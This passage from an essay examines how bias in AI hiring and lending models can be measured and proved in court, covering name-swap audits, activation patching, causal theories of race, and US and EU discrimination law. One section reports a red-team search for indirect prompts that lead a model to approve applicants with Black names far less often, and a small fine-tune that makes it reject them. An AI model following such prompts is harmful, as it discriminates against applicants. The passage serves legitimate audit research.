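*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sets out which conclusions an intervention can support. If editing a direction changes a model's behavior, researchers can conclude that the edit has that effect on the prompts they tested, but not that the direction is the model's own mechanism for the behavior or that the effect will carry over to other prompts.

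The edit by Karvonen and Marks is better evidence about ordinary decisions than the steering experiments, because it started from a gap that the models already showed. It also moved each score to a point between the two group averages, whereas strong steering can push scores far outside the normal range. The result supports the conclusion that the gap depended on the edited directions, but it doesn't show that those directions represent only race.

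Shih and colleagues also describe a more convincing test, which checks whether an edited value affects later steps correctly. They trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then changed the models' internal representation of that state. The models usually applied the next move to the new state, and a different move changed the result accordingly. An auditor could test a screening model in a similar way. If names affect decisions only when the prompt describes the company's culture, then shifting the ethnicity direction by a natural amount should also affect decisions only with those prompts.

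### Sensitivity as a risk under new prompts

Tripathy and Buckmann could reply that equal decisions on today's prompt are little comfort if another prompt would bring the bias out. They tested this directly by having a second model, Gemma 4 31B, search for instructions that would lower approvals for applicants with Black names without openly asking for discrimination. These are the best instructions from four searches, tested on 500 new pairs of applications:

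| What the instructions told the model to consider | White names approved | Black names approved |
|---|---|---|
| Overall presentation, including the name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| How well the name and location fit the area's usual borrowers | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Career path and place of residence | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Whether the applicant seems familiar or unusual | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two largest gaps came from instructions that told the model to judge the applicant's name, so the model will discriminate if asked indirectly. This matters if a lender might write such instructions. The third result is more worrying for an employer or lender acting in good faith, because the instructions didn't mention names and the model still approved applicants with Black names half as often as those with white names.

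The researchers also trained the model to reject applicants with Black names by adjusting just 5,888 of its roughly 12 billion weights. This shows how small a change could undo the model's equal treatment, but it is weak evidence of an existing bias, since almost any model that can tell two sets of names apart could learn to treat them differently.

The hiring study is the best support for the reply. Adding ordinary text from careers pages to the prompt, without any search for harmful instructions, was enough to produce racial gaps of up to 12 points in models that previously had almost none. A model that treats names equally in one prompt can therefore treat them differently in another that an employer might reasonably write.

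None of these studies showed that the models most sensitive to steering develop the largest gaps under new prompts, so we don't yet know whether steering can identify the models at risk. In an early attempt at a related prediction, Karvonen and Marks looked for race and gender features that affected the choice between "yes" and "no" in simple tests. They saw hints that models with more of these features later showed larger gaps in realistic tests. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and because the method did not consistently predict which instructions would fail.

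Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding a demographic difference to a model's activations does not systematically change its decisions. A model could fail this test when the added difference is 40 times its natural size, yet treat no two real applicants differently. A more useful test would start at the natural size, increase it gradually, and compare each result with the effect of adding a vector of equal length in an unrelated direction. If decisions began to change at two or three times the natural size, and only along the demographic direction, the auditor would have good reason to repeat the name-swap audit with many more prompts.

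## From evidence of influence to a finding of discrimination

Suppose an applicant with a B name sues the employer in the running example and submits the audit as evidence. The employer could accept all the audit's results and still deny discrimination, because the auditor changed names rather than ethnicity, which is what the law protects. The court would have to decide whether an effect of a name is an effect of race, and whether the law forbids that effect.

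### Whether race can be a cause

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman et al., 2025) describes a problem that affects every name-swap audit. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes someone to treat her worse. A causal model can include race as a cause only if race can be changed alone and the results traced, a requirement called modularity. But on a widely held view, race is socially constructed, partly from norms about names, schools and jobs. Changing an applicant's race from Black to white while leaving "Howard University" on the résumé also changes what the university suggests about the applicant. If race can't change alone, causal models can't represent racial discrimination.

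Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu developed this argument and accept its conclusion. Other scholars have looked for something close to race that can change while everything else stays the same.

Greiner and Rubin propose studying the effect of the decision-maker's perception of race. This suits language models, because an inferred attribute is much like a perception and an auditor with the weights can try to change it. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) raises Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection that a cue that changes perceived race may also change other impressions, so perception may be no easier to isolate than race itself. The proposal could also miss some cases. OLMo 2 never guessed that users who wrote in African American English were Black, but the dialect still changed its advice. If the model registered no race, this would not count as racial discrimination under the proposal,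 even if Black users got worse advice.

Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components, such as dialect and neighborhood, and count worse treatment caused by any component as discrimination. An auditor can test each component separately. But if language is one of the components, an employer who needs a Mandarin speaker would discriminate by asking for one. Critics also object that the effect of one component is not the effect of the whole category.

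Weinberger proposes that signals of race cause the worse treatment. This proposal comes closest to describing a name-swap audit, but a name can also signal class or age, so its effect may have nothing to do with race.

### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues argue that all these responses wrongly assume that a causal model must describe everything at one level. Their alternative, causal abstraction, uses two. For example, if a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say either that it pecked because the object is crimson or that it pecked because the object is red. An alignment connects the two descriptions by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing crimson to cyan has the same effect on the bird as changing red to blue.

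In the same way, race can be a higher-level description of names, ancestry, schooling and other features. Nobody can change race without changing some of these, but that is no more of a problem than being unable to change whether something is red without changing its shade.

Auditors can also use the framework to check whether an average effect describes the names as a group. Suppose five B names lower the interview rate by 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 points. The average is 3 points and each name's effect is close to it, so "B names lower the rate by 3 points" is a fair summary. If four names had no effect and the fifth lowered the rate by 15 points, the average would still be 3 points, but all of it would come from one name.

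The main objection is that someone has to choose the alignment. One auditor might include only names in ethnicity, while another includes colleges and dialect, and they could reach opposite verdicts. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice requires moral judgment. Their framework requires each side to list the features it counts as part of race, which a court can then examine, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

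Another objection is that a claim of discrimination explains what a decision consists in, not what caused it. Mossé and colleagues reply that this objection confuses two causal claims. An applicant can lose a job because she belongs to a group or because of the social norms that define the group, and a causal model with two levels can represent both.

### Which features to hold fixed

Leavitt argues that researchers can measure several effects of race and have to choose among them. Each is a difference of the form

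*y*(1, *v*) − *y*(0, *v*′),

where *y* is the decision, 1 and 0 stand for the two racial groups, and *v* and *v*′ are the other features of the two people. The all-else-equal effect gives both people the same features. The within-race effect gives each person features typical of their own group.

Suppose the résumés in the running example list one of two colleges, and the interview rates are as follows:

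| | College typical of group A | College typical of group B |
|---|---|---|
| **A name** | 60% | 54% |
| **B name** | 57% | 51% |

If half of the résumés list each college, A names get 57% and B names 54%, the original three-point gap. If instead 80% of real A applicants attended the first college and 80% of real B applicants attended the second, the same model gives rates of 58.8% and 52.2%, a gap of 6.6 points.

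The choice of which effect to estimate can determine whether a study finds anything. When Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates, the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect showed a clear preference.

A name-swap audit measures the all-else-equal effect, so it can understate how much worse a model treats a group in practice. But the within-race effect includes differences that an employer may have good reason to consider.

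### Separating qualifications from proxies

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tries to separate the differences an employer may consider from those it may not. It uses path-specific effects, which extend causal mediation to several routes at once. The business necessity path, named after the legal defense, runs from the protected attribute through education and work experience to the model's score. The redlining path runs through names and addresses.

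Suppose an auditor combines the qualifications of one group with the names and addresses of the other and gets these interview rates:

| | Names and addresses of group A | Names and addresses of group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualifications of group A** | 60% | 57% |
| **Qualifications of group B** | 55% | 50% |

The total gap is 10 points (60 − 50). Changing only the qualifications lowers the rate by 5 points with A names and by 7 with B names. Yu and colleagues average the two, which gives 6 points for the business necessity path. Changing only the names and addresses lowers the rate by 3 or 5 points, depending on the qualifications, so the redlining path accounts for 4. The two paths add up to the full 10 points because this example has no direct effect, such as a photograph on a résumé could create.

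To apply the method, they generated 60,800 résumés for five occupations, using US population surveys so that education, experience and location vary with demographics as they do among real workers. They tested four language models and four models that also process images, and found five patterns of discrimination that overall gaps between groups did not show.

The design has limits that matter in court. It assumes that first names depend only on gender and age and that race affects only surnames, so it gives no special role to the distinctively Black first names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used. Addresses give only the state, although redlining originally meant refusing loans to particular neighborhoods. Placing education on the business necessity path does not show that the job requires a degree. Yu and colleagues call their division one plausible choice among others, and an employer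 would have to defend it for each job.

### Disparate treatment in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from treating people worse "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The usual test is but-for causation, which the Supreme Court described in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A name-swap audit does nearly the same thing, except that it changes a name that signals the attribute rather than the attribute itself.

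In 1991, Congress added a second test, which is met if a protected attribute was a motivating factor, even if other factors also contributed. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway has still broken the law, but does not have to pay damages or hire the applicant. Federal age claims, and race claims under an older law, Section 1981, require but-for causation.

The difference matters when a name shifts the model's log odds without changing its decision. Suppose the log odds of "yes" are −1.0 with an A name and −1.3 with a B name. The model rejects the applicant either way, so the name is not a but-for cause. The applicant could still argue that the name was a motivating factor, but an audit that records only yes-or-no decisions would miss the evidence for this.

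Disparate treatment also requires intent, which is harder to establish for a model. Plaintiffs often prove an employer's intent indirectly, by showing that its stated reason is false. The Supreme Court allowed juries to draw this inference in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), because people who give false reasons often have something to hide. A model that leaves an applicant's ethnicity out of its explanation may have been unable to detect that ethnicity affected its decision, so the omission is much weaker evidence of intent than a person's false reason. An audit that finds such an influence can still help a plaintiff if the employer adopts the model's explanation as its own, because it can show that the explanation is incomplete.

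### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

Disparate impact does not require intent. The doctrine began with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). A plaintiff must first show that a practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that does less harm.

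For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule: a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests a disparate impact. The ratio is 54/57, or 0.95, in the running example and 50/60, or 0.83, in the path-specific example, so both pass. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count if they are statistically and practically significant.

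*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) builds the four-fifths rule into an automated audit that adds demographic details to résumés and labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". A pass can mislead. Disparate treatment has no 20% allowance, so rejecting even one applicant because of race can break the law. The rule was also meant for the selection rates of real applicants, who differ in their qualifications, and an audit that holds qualifications fixed does not measure those rates.

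The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That September, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, said it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The Justice Department said that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the Education Department dropped its own rule in July.

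The EEOC also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan went to the White House for review. The National Law Review gives a projected effective date of January 2027 and notes that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

Employers can still face disparate-impact liability because the June opinion lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The opinion also leaves private lawsuits and state laws in place, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But applicants can no longer count on the federal government to investigate, so more of the cost of gathering evidence falls on them.

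### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favorably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages people of a particular origin without adequate justification. Other directives extend these rules to sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work.

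Audit evidence is more powerful under EU law than under US law for two reasons. Direct discrimination in the EU does not require intent, and once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. A well-controlled name-swap audit could provide such facts.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Systems that evaluate job candidates are high-risk under the Act, so their providers must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants about its use. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. An employer who only passed on the model's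 stated reasons could leave out an influence that mattered.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of these duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Employers should therefore check the current text for the date that applies to them.

### New York City's audit law

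New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law applies to employers that use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

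The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The law sets no passing score and does not cover age or disability. It also does not require a name-swap audit, so a tool can comply without anyone testing whether names change its decisions.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided

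The leading US case about screening software shows how courts handle inferred attributes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools could infer his race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation year. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools.

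The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because, even if Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, that would not mean it intended them. Mobley can ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerges.

In June 2026, she ruled on a revised complaint with three more plaintiffs. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe four results:

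- The claims under California's anti-discrimination law can proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are.
- One plaintiff can pursue a disability claim based on proxies for illness, such as medical leave.
- A claim of racial discrimination against Asian Americans is out, because the plaintiff had no permission to add it.
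- A theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff is out for the same reason.

In her ruling on proxies, Judge Lin held only that the new allegations fell within the changes she had already permitted, not that relying on a proxy for disability is discrimination.

The ruling also did not decide the facts. No court has found that Workday's tools infer protected attributes or disadvantage anyone. The company says its technology considers only job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

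Karvonen and Marks found that other models favored candidates from Morehouse and Howard, but Workday's tools could behave differently, so the plaintiffs need evidence about those tools.

### An argument from the model's internals

If a plaintiff could examine a model's activations, they might try to prove disparate treatment with this argument:

1. The model encoded the applicant's race.
2. That encoding changed the decision.
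3. A decision that depends on an encoding of race is treatment "because of" race.
4. Therefore, the employer discriminated.

A probe can support the first step and patching the second. The other two are legal claims that no experiment can establish.

### Labeling a direction "race"

The employer will probably object first that the direction represents something other than race, perhaps class or national origin. The probe for white patients, for example, mostly picked up words such as "Russia".

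Title VII also protects national origin, which sometimes weakens this objection. A model that penalizes applicants for seeming Russian, for example, may be discriminating on that ground instead. Title VII does not protect class, however. The EU's Court of Justice also distinguished between related attributes in *Jyske Finans* (2017), holding that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

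The plaintiff can answer with the tests described earlier. If patching between high-status and low-status names from the same group leaves decisions unchanged, class is an unlikely explanation. If a direction found from names also accounts for the effect of a college or a dialect, it represents something that several cues for the group share. The direction's label is still an interpretation, as is the claim that a particular name signals race.

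### From an average effect to one rejection

Even a well-labeled direction may explain only an average. In the running example, the model rejected 460 résumés under their B names and recommended interviews for 60 of them under their A names. Without further evidence, the probability that a rejected B applicant would have got an interview with an A name is at most about 13%, and some of those 60 differences are random. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

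An average effect is enough for some claims. In May 2025, the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* provisionally let applicants over 40 proceed together because they could use common evidence to show whether the system disadvantages older people.

By rerunning one applicant's résumé many times with each name, an auditor can estimate at least how many rejections would have been interviews under another name. The résumé discussed earlier got an interview in 85% of runs with the A name and 30% with the B name. In 100 runs with each name, that means 85 interviews with the A name, and 30 interviews and 70 rejections with the B name. At most 30 of the 85 A-name interviews can be paired with B-name interviews, so at least 55 must be paired with rejections, however the random draws line up. So at least 55 of the 70 rejections, or 79%, would have been interviews under the A name.

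With only 20 runs per name, the true difference could be as small as 30 points, which would lower the figure to about 42%. If 200 runs per name gave the same rates, the figure would be at least about 67%. With enough runs, the auditor could therefore show, without looking inside the model, that the name probably caused this applicant's rejection. Patching would add evidence that the effect passed through an encoding of ethnicity.

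### Intent in a machine

The employer can also object that a model has no intentions and that nobody at the company wanted to disadvantage group B. The 2024 ruling in Mobley's case supports this objection, since even awareness of the effects was not enough to show intent.

Disparate treatment does not require hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required women to contribute more to their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The employer had no ill will toward women, but its rule treated people differently because of their sex. If a model applies a rule such as "lower the score for group B" and an employer adopts the model's decisions, a plaintiff can argue that the employer has adopted the rule.

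The weakness in this reply is that the pension plan stated its rule openly, whereas an employer may not know that its model's weights contain one. Internal evidence could help the plaintiff by showing that the model responds to a representation of ethnicity and not merely to features that are more common in one group. The case would then look more like the pension plan and less like a neutral test with unequal results, but the evidence would still not show what the employer knew. The argument becomes stronger if the employer sees such evidence and keeps using the model unchanged, although a court might still call that mere awareness.

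In the EU, the objection has little force, because direct discrimination does not depend on intent.

### When the model favors a minority

Many of the gaps in recent audits favor women or minority applicants. US employment law can still treat these gaps as discrimination, and it does not accept as a general defense that they make up for bias elsewhere. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof, so a white man whom a model rejected because of his name could bring the same claim as a Black woman rejected because of hers.

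US law allows some voluntary affirmative action plans. In June 2026, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on them, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse the Supreme Court decisions that permit such plans. Those decisions are unlikely to protect an employer who didn't know about the model's preference, because they concern plans of limited scope that employers adopted deliberately.

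Correcting the gap can also create legal risk for an employer. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden adjusting scores on employment tests by race or sex, so adding three points for every applicant with a B name could violate it. Affine concept editing seems safer because it gives every applicant the same neutral encoding, but a court might still ask why the employer used racial categories to build the edit.

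A finding of discrimination also requires that someone bound by the law treated a person worse. If a recruiter reads every application and ignores the model's recommendation, the encoding may have changed the model's output without changing anyone's chances of getting a job.

### Whether audits are enough

One position is that audits can establish everything a court needs, and that internal evidence only corroborates them. The but-for test concerns outcomes, so if changing the name changes the decision, the layer responsible is legally irrelevant. If the decision stays the same, a sensitive direction inside the model has harmed nobody. That is a good reason not to treat Tripathy and Buckmann's steering results as evidence of discrimination against the applicants in their audit, who got nearly equal approvals.

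On the other view, some cases require internal evidence because no audit can isolate the demographic cue in them. Replacing a dialect or a college changes more than the cue, so the employer can attribute any difference in treatment to style or quality.

The college test by Karvonen and Marks best shows what examining a model's internals can add. It linked the models' preference for historically Black colleges to how the models responded to names, a link that could not have been found by comparing the colleges alone.

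The first position is more convincing for names, even in one person's case, because rerunning a résumé with the name changed is simpler and involves fewer assumptions than patching the model. The second position is right about entangled cues, but internal evidence is also hardest to check in those cases. An auditor who can't build a clean pair of texts has no measured total effect to compare with the effect of the patch. Internal evidence is then most useful for choosing between explanations of a gap that other evidence has already established.

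### Access, reproducibility and expert testimony

Plaintiffs may be unable to get the evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in the Workday case refused to order the company to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. She did order Workday to produce workforce reports it had prepared for the government, since these could show what the company knew about demographic disparities.

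Privilege covers Workday's tests but not the behavior of its tools, so an outside expert could in principle run new tests. Internal evidence is harder to get. An employer that rents a model from another company may be unable to provide the model's weights, for the same reason that Workday did not have to provide its customers' data. A court could let a neutral expert test the model under a confidentiality order.

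European claimants face similar obstacles. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whom the employer had hired, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination.

The evidence also has to be about the model that made the decision. Providers update and retire models, and a small change to a prompt can create or remove a gap. An employer should keep the exact model version, prompt, settings and application text. If the provider has retired the model, nobody can run the résumé through it again, and results from its successor are weak evidence about the original decision.

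In US federal courts, a party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony probably rests on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges consider whether others have tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether experts generally accept it. Name-swap audits do well on these criteria because social scientists have used them for decades and McNemar's test has a known rate of false positives. Patching does less well because two experts could choose different layers or directions and get different results, and nobody has established how often the method would wrongly attribute an ordinary decision to race.

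Experts could reduce this problem by fixing the layer, direction and controls in advance, and by testing the method on models with planted biases. The opposing expert should be able to repeat the whole analysis. A tool-generated description of an activation would be much harder to defend, because the tool can invent details.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
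| Correct guesses from anonymized text | The text reveals the attribute | Whether the model uses it |
| Selection rates of real applicants | A group does worse, as in disparate impact | Whether qualifications explain the gap |
| Path-specific effects | How much of a gap passes through qualifications or proxies | Whether the qualifications are necessary for the job |
| Name-swap audit with controls | The cue, and probably the attribute, changes decisions on average | Intent, and which applicants it affected |
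| Repeated runs of one application | The cue probably changed this applicant's result | Whether the cue's effect is an effect of race |
| Reasons that omit the attribute | The stated reasons are incomplete, if an audit shows an influence | Whether anyone meant to hide it |
| The model's own denial or admission | Very little without other evidence | Nearly everything |
| Probe | The activations contain information about the attribute | Whether the decision depends on it |
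| Patching or neutralizing the encoding | The effect passes through the edited part of the activations | Whether "race" is the right label, and intent |
| Strong steering | The model can respond to the direction | Whether it affects any ordinary decision |
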